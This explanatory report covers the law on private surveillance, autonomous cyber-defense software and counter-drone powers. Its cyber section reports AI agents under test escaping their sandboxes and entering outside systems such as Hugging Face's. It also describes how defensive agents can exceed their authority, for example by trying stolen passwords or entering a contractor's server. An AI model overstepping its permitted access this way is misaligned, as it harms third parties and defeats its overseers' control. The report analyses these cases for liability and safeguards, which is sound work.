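The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, but it restrains only the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no official had taken part in the theft. The victim could still sue the thieves. Similarly, a shop that films its customers does not violate the Fourth Amendment, though it may violate a privacy statute.

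Different rules apply if a company acts as an instrument of the police. A shop that saves footage for its own reasons and later reports a theft is acting privately. But if a detective asks the shop to point a camera at a suspect's house across the street, a court may treat the filming as a government search.

The police may also need a warrant for records that a private company collected on its own. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a person's phone location records because they reveal so much about the person's life. It is disputed whether license plate records are similar, since a camera records a car only when it drives past, though a dense network of cameras can still show where someone works, worships and sleeps. In October 2026, a federal judge ruled that the technology was a dragnet surveillance system, according to The Atlanta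 Focal's *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026).

By November 2026, members of Congress were backing at least nine bills on license plate readers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Stop Flock Abuse Act on September 30. It would limit data storage to 10 days, down from the 30 days Flock now allows in many cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hawley and Sanders Introduce Separate Bills to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). The bill would require officers to get written approval before each search and supervisors to audit the searches. It would also bar plate-reader companies and local governments from selling or sharing data with third parties outside government.

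Two days later, Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Ban Flock Act. Smalley (2026) reported in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* that the bill would stop federal agencies from using plate readers and deny federal funding to states that deploy them. It would also let people sue the federal government if its use of plate readers violated their rights.

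Neither proposal appears to prohibit a shop from installing a plate reader. Hawley's bill could stop a supplier from passing one shop's records to another, but its sharing ban would still let the supplier give them to the police. The Ban Flock Act would mainly reduce the number of government agencies that could use them.

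## Cyber-defense software that acts on its own

An intruder using automated tools can act faster than a security team can read the alerts, so companies often let software respond by itself on their own networks. In 2026, AI agents being tested at two leading developers got into other organizations' systems, which raised the question of whether anyone commits a crime when software breaks in without being told to.

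### Two government contests

Antivirus programs have removed known malware automatically for decades, but specialists long did the work of finding and repairing unknown flaws. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, set out to automate that work with the Cyber Grand Challenge. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, according to DARPA's *CGC*.

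In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, each machine received programs that no competitor had seen before. Without human help, it had to find flaws, prove them by attacking its rivals' copies, and repair its own copy. DARPA also checked that a repaired program still worked and had not become too slow, according to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018). Brumley's company won with its system, Mayhem. If a repair slowed a program by more than 5%, Mayhem might keep the flawed version unless it detected signs of an attack.

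DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. This time the systems could use large language models, and they worked on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seven finalists ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each system had to prove each flaw with an input that made the program misbehave, write a repair, judge whether warnings from other tools were correct, and group its findings by flaw, but it did not attack its rivals.

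| | Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 82 sets of purpose-built programs | 53 tasks based on real programs, with 63 planted flaws |
| Time without human help | 10 to 12 hours | About 143 hours |
| Flaws found | Proven in 20 of the 82 sets | 54 planted, 18 real |
| Flaws repaired | Not counted | 43 planted, 11 real |
| Cost per task | No comparable figure | About $152 |

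The 2016 results come from a summary by the security specialist Chris Eagle, quoted by Auto (2017), in *DARPA CGC Recap*. Eagle did not count repairs, but one team in the qualifying round reported that its system had rewritten 94 of 131 flawed programs in 24 hours (*How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge*, Trail of Bits, 2015). The closest cost figure from that period is 28 cents per new bug, which comes from Brumley's separate scan of 37,391 programs and excludes repairs.

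The 2025 results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Zhang and colleagues, who used the competition's database, report that the teams repaired 12 of 25 real flaws, rather than the 18 flaws counted earlier.

According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, $152 is the average cost of one success, which could be a proof, a repair, a judgment on a warning or a correct grouping. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws that DARPA says they repaired, although several teams often repaired the same flaw.

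The systems were also less reliable than one might infer from the totals. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through the final, and another crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The share of correct repairs ranged from 23% to 100% across teams and was 84% for the winner.

The organizers ran both contests on isolated networks, so neither tested whether a system would stay out of strangers' computers. The teams in the 2016 contest had all agreed to let their machines attack one another, but a company on the internet has no such agreement with the owners of other computers.

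### What commercial products do

By late 2026, companies could buy software to repair code and to respond to intruders. Google announced its code-repair agent, CodeMender, in October 2025, after it had contributed 72 repairs to open-source projects. Google's researchers reviewed every repair before submitting it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that finalists in DARPA's competition, encouraged by a $1.4 million bonus fund, had found 83 flaws in real software by March 2026.

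Software that responds to intruders often has more freedom to act on its own, because it must act quickly and staff can undo most of its actions. Microsoft's attack disruption feature acts without human approval. Darktrace, a British security company, lets customers choose whether its product acts alone or waits for confirmation. Suppliers such as CrowdStrike also use language models to sort alerts, so analysts have fewer false alarms to read.

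One case shows both the need for such tools and a problem with them. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face used AI to analyze the attack, but according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), leading commercial AI services blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use an openly available model on its own servers.

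### One automated response, step by step

Suppose an intruder enters a hospital group's network through a flaw in its payroll software and steals an accountant's password. The group's defensive software might respond as follows.

1. It detects that the accountant's account has logged in from a new country at 3 a.m. and is copying thousands of files. An accountant working late on a business trip could produce the same signals.
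2. It judges how likely an attack is and acts if the likelihood exceeds a set threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also interrupts more legitimate work.
3. It isolates the accountant's laptop by blocking every connection except the one the security team uses. A mistake matters little with a laptop, but isolating the server that delivers laboratory results could delay treatment.
4. It disables the account and ends its open sessions. The most troublesome mistake would be to lock out the administrator who could reverse the other mistakes.
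5. It patches the payroll software. A bad patch may stop the program from working, or leave the flaw open while everyone believes the software has closed it.

People usually notice a wrongly isolated laptop or disabled account quickly, because someone cannot work. A bad patch can go unnoticed for much longer. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws from DARPA's 2025 final to two simple patching tools that used a language model from February 2025. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one tool's repairs and 46% of the other's, even though all of them had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected repairs only hid the crash, and one made an image program produce the wrong colors. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a company that relies on the same kind of tests could still miss them.

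The best-known outage caused by security software shows how far a mistake can spread, although it involved no autonomous decision. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to the data its Falcon software uses to recognize attacks. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program let the update through. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the bad data crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

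People at CrowdStrike wrote and released the update, but customers' machines installed it automatically, without the customers' approval. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon, but that setting did not cover this kind of update. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. Staged releases would also suit autonomous agents, because many customers may use the same model, and it could make the same mistake on all their networks at once.

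### How an agent can leave its owner's network

A company that hacks back normally decides to do so, but its software agent can enter someone else's computer without the company having made that decision. This can happen because contracts partly determine which systems the company controls and which belong to others, and the agent may have no information about those contracts.

A company may rent cloud storage or software that its provider runs for many customers. An agent with overly broad permissions could shut down a shared service to stop an intruder and interrupt other customers' work.

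Suppliers' machines raise a similar problem. If a maintenance contractor's server is spreading malware, the company may block its connection to that server. But if the agent logs in through that connection to delete the malware, it enters the contractor's computer, and the contractor may have agreed to the connection only for receiving orders and invoices.

An agent may also discover passwords that the intruder stole from other companies. A human investigator should know not to try them, but an agent told to find out how far the theft has spread might test them by logging in. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that an agent can exceed its authority without malicious intent, simply by pursuing its assigned goal.

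The US law on defensive measures would not protect the company in the last two examples unless the other organizations had consented in writing.

### Whether there is a crime if nobody intended the access

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the agents which had entered Hugging Face were its own models under test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. Neither case involved a defensive product, but a defensive agent that left its owner's network would raise the same legal questions.

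The basic offense under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access to a computer. According to Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, no court has decided how to apply this requirement when an AI system causes the intrusion. They argue that a company could still be liable for recklessness if it disabled a capable model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks, because part of the act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result.

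This argument runs into difficulty because the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite Robert Morris, whose conviction was upheld by an appeals court in 1991. The self-copying program he released in 1988 spread much further and did more harm than he expected, but he had designed it to enter other people's computers. They also cite a 2021 civil case in which a customer accused Porsche of damaging a car's electronics with a remote update. Porsche had deliberately sent that update to the car, whereas nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have chosen to enter the outside systems.

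British law has a similar gap. HSF Kramer explains that a person commits the basic offense under the Computer Misuse Act only if they know the access is unauthorized. A more serious offense covers people who are reckless about the harm their act may cause, but they must still know that the act is unauthorized. Mishcon de Reya therefore asks, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real harm.

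Prosecutors cannot easily avoid the problem by charging the company instead of its staff. Software is not an employee, and in the United States a company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*.

On August 5, 2026, a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the 1986 act over shopping agents made by the AI company Perplexity. The court held that the user, not the AI tool, was accessing Amazon's site, according to Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026). If other courts apply this reasoning to defensive agents, a company that orders its agent to search an attacker's server will be the one accessing that server. But Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that the agents in the Amazon case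 were acting for human users, so the decision does not settle what happens when an agent accesses a system without anyone asking it to.

The hardest cases for a private operator are those in which an intrusion was neither directly ordered nor accidental. A company might tell its agent to recover stolen files by any available means, or keep using an agent that it knows has already entered a supplier's server. A jury could infer intent from either choice. In a June 2026 executive order, the president told the attorney general to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to access computers illegally. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but it does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

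### Who had to report the intrusions

The victim's duties are the same whether the intruder is a person or a program. HSF Kramer explains that an organization covered by European data protection law generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator. NIS2, an EU law on the cybersecurity of important services, requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

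These deadlines start when the victim becomes aware of the incident, so a victim that never notices never faces one. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected the intrusion. In such cases, the agent's owner may be the only one able to give a warning.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Whether an intrusion counts as serious depends on its consequences. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about an earlier incident, in which its agents allegedly took control of a German website in May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

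This duty applies to the model's developer, not to a company that only uses the model for defense. The developer must report to the authorities rather than to the victim. If the hospital group's agent entered a supplier's server, their contract might be the only thing requiring the group to tell the supplier.

### The European inquiry

On July 31, 2026, European Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, as reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). Two days later the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. By late August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

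According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The office's requests covered test-environment security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected organizations in the EU.

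*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson for the Commission said it had only sent requests so far and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal obstacle is the act's exemption for research, because both companies were testing their models. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is doubtful that this phrase includes a simulated test that reached real systems by accident.

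The inquiry will not directly set rules for companies that buy defensive agents. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not cover most of these agents either. Those requirements will apply to AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but the act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

### Proposed controls and official guidance

The most basic control is to limit what an agent can reach. HSF Kramer recommends restricting it to the platforms it needs and treating this containment as a legal control as well as a technical one. For a defensive agent, the company would list the machines and accounts it owns or has permission to change, and a separate barrier would block everything else. Instructions alone are not enough; for example, Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments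 connected.

A company can also require a person to approve anything the agent does outside the company's network. The delay would rarely matter, since the agent could still block an attack at the network's edge while it waited for approval. The approver should check whether the owner of any computer the agent would enter has consented. An approver who knowingly allows unauthorized access may commit the crime that prosecutors could not prove if the software had acted alone, so approvers have a strong reason to be careful.

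Logs help establish what happened and who was responsible. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards before making it, including the risk assessment and who approved it. A useful log would record a defensive agent's instructions, permissions and actions, and the company would store it where the agent could not change it.

Registration would link each agent to its owner. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on July 16, and five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source. A register might have shortened that delay, but only if the agents had carried an identifier that Hugging Face could read. Even a registered agent would look like another person if it logged in with that person's password.

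Several official bodies recommend some of these controls. Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents in January 2026 that advises companies to limit agents' access and require human approval at important points. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025 and has begun work on how to identify agents. In guidance published the same month, CISA and its foreign partners recommended keeping people responsible for safety decisions when AI is used in industrial control systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, but the duties in the AI Act are binding.

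| Measure | Whom it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against unauthorized access | Anyone, including companies that use defensive agents | Yes |
| NIS2 incident reporting | Operators of important services in the EU | Yes, through national laws |
| AI Act duties for the most capable models | Developers of those models | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | No |
| Guidance from Singapore, NIST and CISA | Companies that choose to follow it | No |

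None of these measures requires a company to register a defensive agent or to get human approval each time the agent acts outside the network. Customers and insurers could still impose such requirements by contract. HSF Kramer recommends that companies using agents check whether their contracts and insurance already cover damage to third parties.

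## Who may stop a drone: counter-drone law in peacetime

A company generally may not stop a drone hovering over its transformers, even though it may immediately block an intruder on its own network. The drone is someone else's aircraft, relies on radio signals that the law protects, and flies in airspace that the state regulates. The United States has gradually given more officials the power to stop drones, and two bills introduced in 2026 would extend that power to private companies. Some European governments have already given it to companies.

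### One drone, several crimes

If a utility's security manager uses a radio receiver to find a drone over an American substation, then jams the drone and makes it crash, he may commit a different federal crime at each step. Using the receiver may violate the Pen/Trap Statute or the Wiretap Act, depending on what it records. Jamming generally violates section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids willful interference with licensed or authorized radio communications. Causing the crash may be aircraft sabotage, the most serious of these offenses.

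Owning the land gives the utility little legal power to stop a drone. American landowners control the air just above the ground, but if a drone trespasses there, they can sue over it rather than destroy it. In 2015 a Kentucky man, William Merideth, shot down a drone he believed was spying on his family. A state judge dismissed the charges, and in 2017 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the drone's owner without deciding whether the drone had trespassed. A utility that installs a jammer should not expect the same leniency, because it has planned the interference.

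Congress has exempted some officials from federal laws that stopping a drone could otherwise break. According to the Department of Justice's *28 CFR Part 124*, which has governed local police since July 2026, officers who comply with the rule may act despite the federal laws on aircraft piracy, aircraft sabotage, computer fraud, interference with satellites, wiretapping and the recording of signaling data. Private companies acting on their own have none of these exemptions.

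### Finding the drone

Radar, cameras and microphones are the safest choices for a private site, and the police rule does not cover them. Michael Torphy, an FBI official, confirmed in July 2026 that stadiums and infrastructure companies may keep using such equipment, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). He said they may also keep using Remote ID, an identification signal that most drones in the United States must broadcast, and other radio detection that does not intercept communications.

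It is hard to tell when using a radio receiver to detect drones legally counts as interception. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, a short guide from a military task force, describes a lawful method in which the receiver measures a signal's frequency, strength and timing, compares them with a library of known drones, and discards the signal's content. With several antennas, it can also locate the drone and its pilot. But the guide notes that private entities cannot use the exceptions to the Pen/Trap Statute, which covers more than content.

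A plant therefore takes less legal risk with a receiver that identifies a drone by the shape of its signal than with one that reads the serial number from the control link. The police rule similarly treats a drone's serial number, speed and takeoff point as protected "control communications" if an officer gets them by interception that needs the exemption, but not if the same facts are available without it.

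### Ways to stop it

Each way of stopping a drone falls under a different combination of laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) links jamming, false signals and hacking mainly to laws on communications, satellites and computers, and physical attacks to laws on aircraft.

| Method | How it works | Main federal laws it may break |
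|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out the control or navigation signal | Section 333 and radio licensing; satellite interference if it blocks GPS; aircraft sabotage if the drone crashes |
| False navigation signals | Make the drone miscalculate its position | Radio licensing; satellite interference; aircraft sabotage if it crashes |
| Takeover | Sends commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act; aircraft piracy; wiretapping if the system reads the control link |
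| Nets and interceptor drones | Catch the drone or ram it | Aircraft sabotage or piracy; flight rules for the interceptor |
| Projectiles and lasers | Damage the drone directly | Aircraft sabotage |

Jamming can affect bystanders even though nothing hits the drone. Some drones now receive their commands over the mobile phone network, so a jammer that blocks them may also cut off phone calls nearby. Others are controlled through a fiber-optic cable that trails behind them, so jamming doesn't work on them. As drones depend less on radio, defenders will have to rely more on nets and interceptors, which most clearly raise questions under aircraft law and can drop debris on people below.

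### From federal agencies to local police

In 2016, Congress gave the Defense and Energy departments power to stop drones over certain military and nuclear sites. The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018 gave similar powers to the Justice and Homeland Security departments, for sites and events such as federal prisons and major public gatherings. Local police could take part only if the FBI deputized them. Owners of private plants had to call for federal help, and few could expect it to arrive before the drone left.

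The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, gave state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies their own counter-drone powers. President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025. The Justice and Homeland Security departments issued an interim rule that took effect on July 1, 2026, before the public had commented on it. They cited the World Cup, which the United States was co-hosting. By June 20, nine days into the tournament, officials had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around American venues.

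An operation to stop drones under the rule involves these steps:

1. An officer passes an online course on detection and a two-week residential course at the FBI's center in Alabama. The officer also needs a federal certificate as a drone pilot.
2. The agency chooses equipment from an approved category. Once the government has listed specific products in that category, the agency must use one of those. In July the list contained 21 systems from seven vendors, according to ASIS International.
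3. The agency notifies the FBI at least 30 days before an operation and submits a plan at least seven days before. A senior official signs the plan, and a lawyer certifies it. Critical infrastructure sites with a continuing need can have a standing plan for up to 365 days.
4. The certified officer judges whether a particular drone is a credible threat, and stops it only if the response is proportionate.
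5. The agency notifies air traffic control within five minutes of activating the system, or as soon as it practically can.
6. It reports the action within 48 hours.

An agency that knowingly skips the required coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

The rule defines a credible threat as one that would lead a reasonable person with the officer's training and experience to see an identifiable risk. Evidence might include a warning from intelligence services, an unusual object attached to the drone, or a pilot who ignores warnings. Repeated flights over the same site also count, but they are not enough alone. The officer needs some present sign that this drone is dangerous before stopping it.

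Even then, the officer must use the least disruptive method that will work, and should warn the pilot first if there is time. The officer may not act if bringing the drone down would endanger the public more than leaving it in the air. The officer has more independence than most other rules on the use of force allow. A police chief can order the officer to hold back but cannot order him to stop a drone that the officer considers harmless, and the agency may not punish him for declining in good faith.

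The system's main weakness is its small size. By July 1, the FBI's center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, and Torphy expected it to train about 150 people a year. At that rate, it will have trained fewer than 900 by the end of 2031, when the powers expire. The country has some 18,000 police agencies. Torphy also said that a local program often costs around $500,000. The rule partly compensates by letting certified agencies help their neighbors.

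### What a private site can do with the police

Private guards cannot make up the shortage because the rule bars contractors, even those hired by the police, from judging threats or operating equipment that stops drones. It also forbids agencies from buying counter-drone protection as a complete service that the contractor controls in practice. A security company may train officers, repair their equipment and provide detection that requires no special authority.

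A power plant's best lawful option is therefore to detect drones itself and arrange for certified police to respond. Guidepost Solutions' *Navigating the SAFER SKIES Act* (2026) recommends agreeing on the details in writing beforehand. The arrangement works best if officers are already on site or can control the equipment remotely, because a police unit half an hour away can do little about a drone that will reach the transformers in less than a minute.

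The SAFER SKIES Act also requires federal agencies to tell Congress whether local forces are sufficient to protect critical infrastructure. Guidepost suggests that if the agencies report that they are not, this could strengthen the case for giving counter-drone powers to private owners.

### The missing exemption for jamming

Even the police's right to jam drones is uncertain. The SAFER SKIES Act exempts them from six sets of criminal provisions but does not mention section 333, the ban on jamming. The day after the rule took effect, a bureau of the Federal Communications Commission tried to fill this gap with a ruling, *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (2026). The bureau concluded that the ban covers private companies and local governments but not the federal government. It reasoned that police acting under the new rule share the federal immunity because federal agencies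 train them, approve their equipment and audit their work.

A private company can share this immunity only by working for a federal agency that has its own counter-drone powers. The agency must have effective control of the equipment, take responsibility for the company's compliance and supervise whoever operates it. A private guard may be able to jam a drone for the Department of Homeland Security but not for the local sheriff. Companies can also jam their own drones to test equipment meant for government use, if they have an experimental license and do not disturb anyone else.

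CTIA, the wireless industry's association, asked the FCC in August 2026 to reconsider four counter-drone actions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports CTIA's argument that the agency cannot create an exemption that Congress left out, and that local police act independently rather than as agents of the federal government. CTIA also wants a monitored pilot program before jamming spreads, because the FCC's temporary permission to use the airwaves does not address accidental interference. The 180-day permission would end in late December 2026.

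CTIA is right that the list of exemptions has an obvious gap. But the same law expressly allows police to interfere with the radio signals that control a drone, and that permission would have little effect if section 333 still made jamming a crime. This argument may be stronger than the one the FCC relied on, but the FCC did not rule on it because it had already found the police immune.

### The bill for private owners

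Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, S. 4380, on April 22, 2026. Supporters of counter-drone powers often cite a drone that crashed near a Pennsylvania substation in 2020. Someone had apparently modified it to cause a short circuit, according to CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*.

The U.S. Senate bill guarantees coverage only to parts of the power system. The secretary of homeland security would choose high-risk sites in consultation with the energy secretary, and would have to include nuclear power stations, key substations, transformer stations and the control centers of the main electricity grid. Cotton has spoken of protecting hospitals and water plants, but the bill would cover them only if the secretary added them.

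The bill would let owners assign the work to employees or contractors with security duties, which the police rule forbids. Homeland Security would have 180 days to set up a certification program with other departments, and could use the FBI's existing school. Certified staff could detect a drone, warn its pilot, take control of it or destroy it, but only as necessary to deal with a "credible threat" to the site's safety or security, a term the bill does not define.

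The bill would require coordination with the Federal Aviation Administration, and the government would have to issue procedures for doing this in real time. Homeland Security would report to Congress on how companies used the power. The bill does not require companies to make the 48-hour report that police must make after each action, but regulators could add that requirement.

The bill would also authorize $250 million in grants for fiscal years 2027 to 2031. That would pay for about 500 company programs if each cost about as much as Torphy's estimate for a police program. The power would end on September 30, 2031, three months before the police's power ends.

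Like the SAFER SKIES Act, the bill omits section 333 from its list of exemptions. The FCC might extend its immunity to certified utility staff, who would also have federal training and approved equipment. But CTIA's objection would be harder to answer for a private company, which is further removed from the federal government than a police force under federal audit. The bill's liability shield, which would treat authorized actions as federal ones, might solve the problem. A cautious utility would still want Congress to add section 333 to the list before it bought a jammer.

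On June 9, Representative Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, introduced H.R. 9232, a companion to the U.S. Senate bill. The Senate bill went to the homeland security committee and the House bill to three committees, including transportation and judiciary. Neither bill appears to have advanced since. In November, five federal departments agreed to coordinate their own counter-drone work more closely and to evaluate technologies before deploying them (Singsit, 2026, *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats*).

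### Why commercial pilots object

Commercial drone pilots often have good reasons to fly near a substation, such as inspecting a neighboring roof, surveying a road or filming a building site. Commercial UAV News warned that, without a clear standard, pilots could lose their equipment because of "a security contractor's judgment call". It also doubted whether Homeland Security could set up a sound certification program in 180 days with four other agencies involved.

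The government could answer part of this complaint by requiring private staff to use the police definition of a credible threat. Careful pilots would still be at risk, because some of the signs in that definition are ambiguous. For example, a pilot on the far side of a building may not hear a warning, and a surveying instrument under a drone may look like a weapon at dusk.

The police rule has another safeguard that would help more. Officers must make reasonable efforts to confirm that the target is not a known authorized aircraft, and someone must keep track of such aircraft if they are likely to be in the area. Utilities could do something similar by publishing a phone number for pilots and recording planned flights near each site. The bill requires coordination with aviation authorities, but they may not know that a roofer is flying a small drone next door.

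Civil liberties groups have warned that badly regulated counter-drone equipment could itself threaten privacy, CBS News reported. Their concern applies to the bill's exemptions from the wiretapping laws, which would let a utility intercept signals that it cannot legally intercept now.

### Europe

European governments have acted faster, though in different ways. Rugamer and colleagues interviewed more than 30 executives, officials and drone experts for their October 2026 survey and found that the technology was developing faster than the rules on who may use it. In several countries it is still unclear who has the right to order a response.

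| Country | Who may detect | Who decides to stop a drone | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | The state and approved operators | The state, or an approved operator within its permit | State services; approved operators and their contractors |
| Poland | The state and infrastructure operators | The state, or designated security units in restricted zones | State forces; those security units |
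| Germany | Operators, within radio and privacy law | The police | The police, with military help in limited cases |
| United Kingdom | Operators, within radio and privacy law | The police and other authorized officials | The police and other authorized officials |

France changed its law after drones flew over critical and military sites, including the nuclear submarine base at Île Longue in December 2025. Before the amendment, article L. 213-2, which EconoTimes identifies as the source of the new power, reserved jamming to state services. The government now wants the vital sites on a newly expanded list to have counter-drone equipment by 2027. It is testing products at a former air base south of Paris so that companies such as the electricity supplier EDF can choose from a catalog. By October the testers had listed 17 counter-drone systems and three companies able to combine them.

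French officials approve each site's plan and equipment in advance, so they make many of the decisions before a drone appears. This should prevent the worst purchases, such as a powerful jammer beside an airport. But when they approve a plan, officials cannot determine whether a particular drone will belong to a saboteur or a photographer.

Poland has gone furthest in practice. Its infrastructure companies have already deployed counter-drone systems and trained with soldiers and police. But two people at transmission companies on NATO's eastern flank told Rugamer and colleagues that they needed more certainty about who is responsible if a falling drone injures someone. They said that without it, companies might hesitate to use the powers they had.

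Germany still treats stopping drones as police work. After a drone carrying explosives turned up near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport in August 2026, Germany blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. By early September the federal government was discussing new counter-drone powers with the states, which run most of the police, according to *Beratungen über Regeln für private Drohnenabwehr* (2026). The interior ministry has since said it is reviewing how infrastructure companies and other private parties could legally take part.

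Under German law, a statute can grant official powers to a private person under state supervision, an arrangement called *Beleihung*. Airline captains keep order on board under such a power. Parliament could likewise give an electricity company's security staff the power to stop drones, but it would have to define that power precisely and make someone in government supervise its use.

In the United Kingdom, a 2021 law lets police order a pilot to land a drone and search people for drones in some circumstances, and senior officers can authorize interference with a drone. A company that jams a drone commits an offense under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, punishable by up to two years in prison, and one that shoots a drone down risks a criminal damage charge. In October 2025 the defence secretary, John Healey, announced plans to let the armed forces, but not companies, shoot down drones near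 military bases.

Some utilities have asked for permission to shoot drones down themselves, while others mainly want clear rules on responsibility or prefer to leave the job to the state. Leonhard Birnbaum, chief executive of the German energy company E.ON, said that operators must assume some attacks will succeed. E.ON has about 2,720 substations in Germany, and protecting them all would cost around $1.4 billion if each cost as much as Torphy's estimate for an American police program.

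The figure is only a rough guide, but it explains why active defense makes sense for a few critical sites and not for a whole network. Lithuania is building a fortified substation near the Russian border, and the Baltic states and Poland plan to store more hard-to-replace equipment. A spare transformer also helps after a storm, a fire or an attack by someone on foot.

### Seconds to decide

A drone flying at 25 meters per second covers a kilometer in 40 seconds. In that time, an officer under the American rule must confirm that it is a drone, check whether it is authorized, judge the threat, consider who is underneath, and choose the least disruptive method. A well-trained officer might manage this, but would have only 12 seconds if the drone appeared 600 meters away at twice that speed, and little more than one second per drone if ten arrived together.

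An attack by ten drones at once is the best argument for letting a machine respond by itself. The machine can track all ten at the same time, and fear or distraction do not slow it. The argument is strongest at a remote site with no people below and no other air traffic, when the drones are clearly attacking and could not be hobby flights.

The American police rule effectively excludes fully automatic engagement, though it does not mention it by name. Certified staff must judge the threat in real time, and a certified operator must be the person who "directly executes the mitigation command or function". An officer who switched on an automatic mode and left would meet neither requirement. Standing by with a stop button would not be enough either, because the rule requires a person to start the action.

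Much of the work can still be automatic. Software may detect drones, rank them and recommend a response. Once the officer gives the command, an interceptor may steer itself to the target. But the officer needs a current reason to think each target dangerous. He could arguably make one judgment about ten drones flying in formation, but he could not approve in advance the destruction of every drone that enters the area overnight.

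The World Cup shows why the requirement matters. A machine programmed to stop every drone in restricted airspace would have acted more than 600 times by June 20, often close to crowds. A better machine would use more than location, but its designers would have to turn "credible threat" into a score and choose a threshold for acting. A threshold low enough to catch an attacker who flew like a lost hobbyist would also bring down the drones of real lost hobbyists.

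Neither the American statutes nor the pending bill for private owners mentions automated engagement. The bill would let only certified personnel use its powers, which suggests that a person would make the decision but does not require one to approve each action. Homeland Security could settle the question by copying the police rule. The agencies that maintain the approved equipment list could also require that a product's automatic mode stay off, since they can set limits on how it operates.

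Rugamer and colleagues describe no European provision on automatic engagement either. French officials could regulate it in the permits that name each site's devices. A permit could, for example, allow an interceptor to launch itself only after a trained person had declared an attack under way, and only inside a fenced area that everyone had left. A person would still judge whether an attack was happening, while the machine would time each shot.

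## Companies that run their own air defense in wartime

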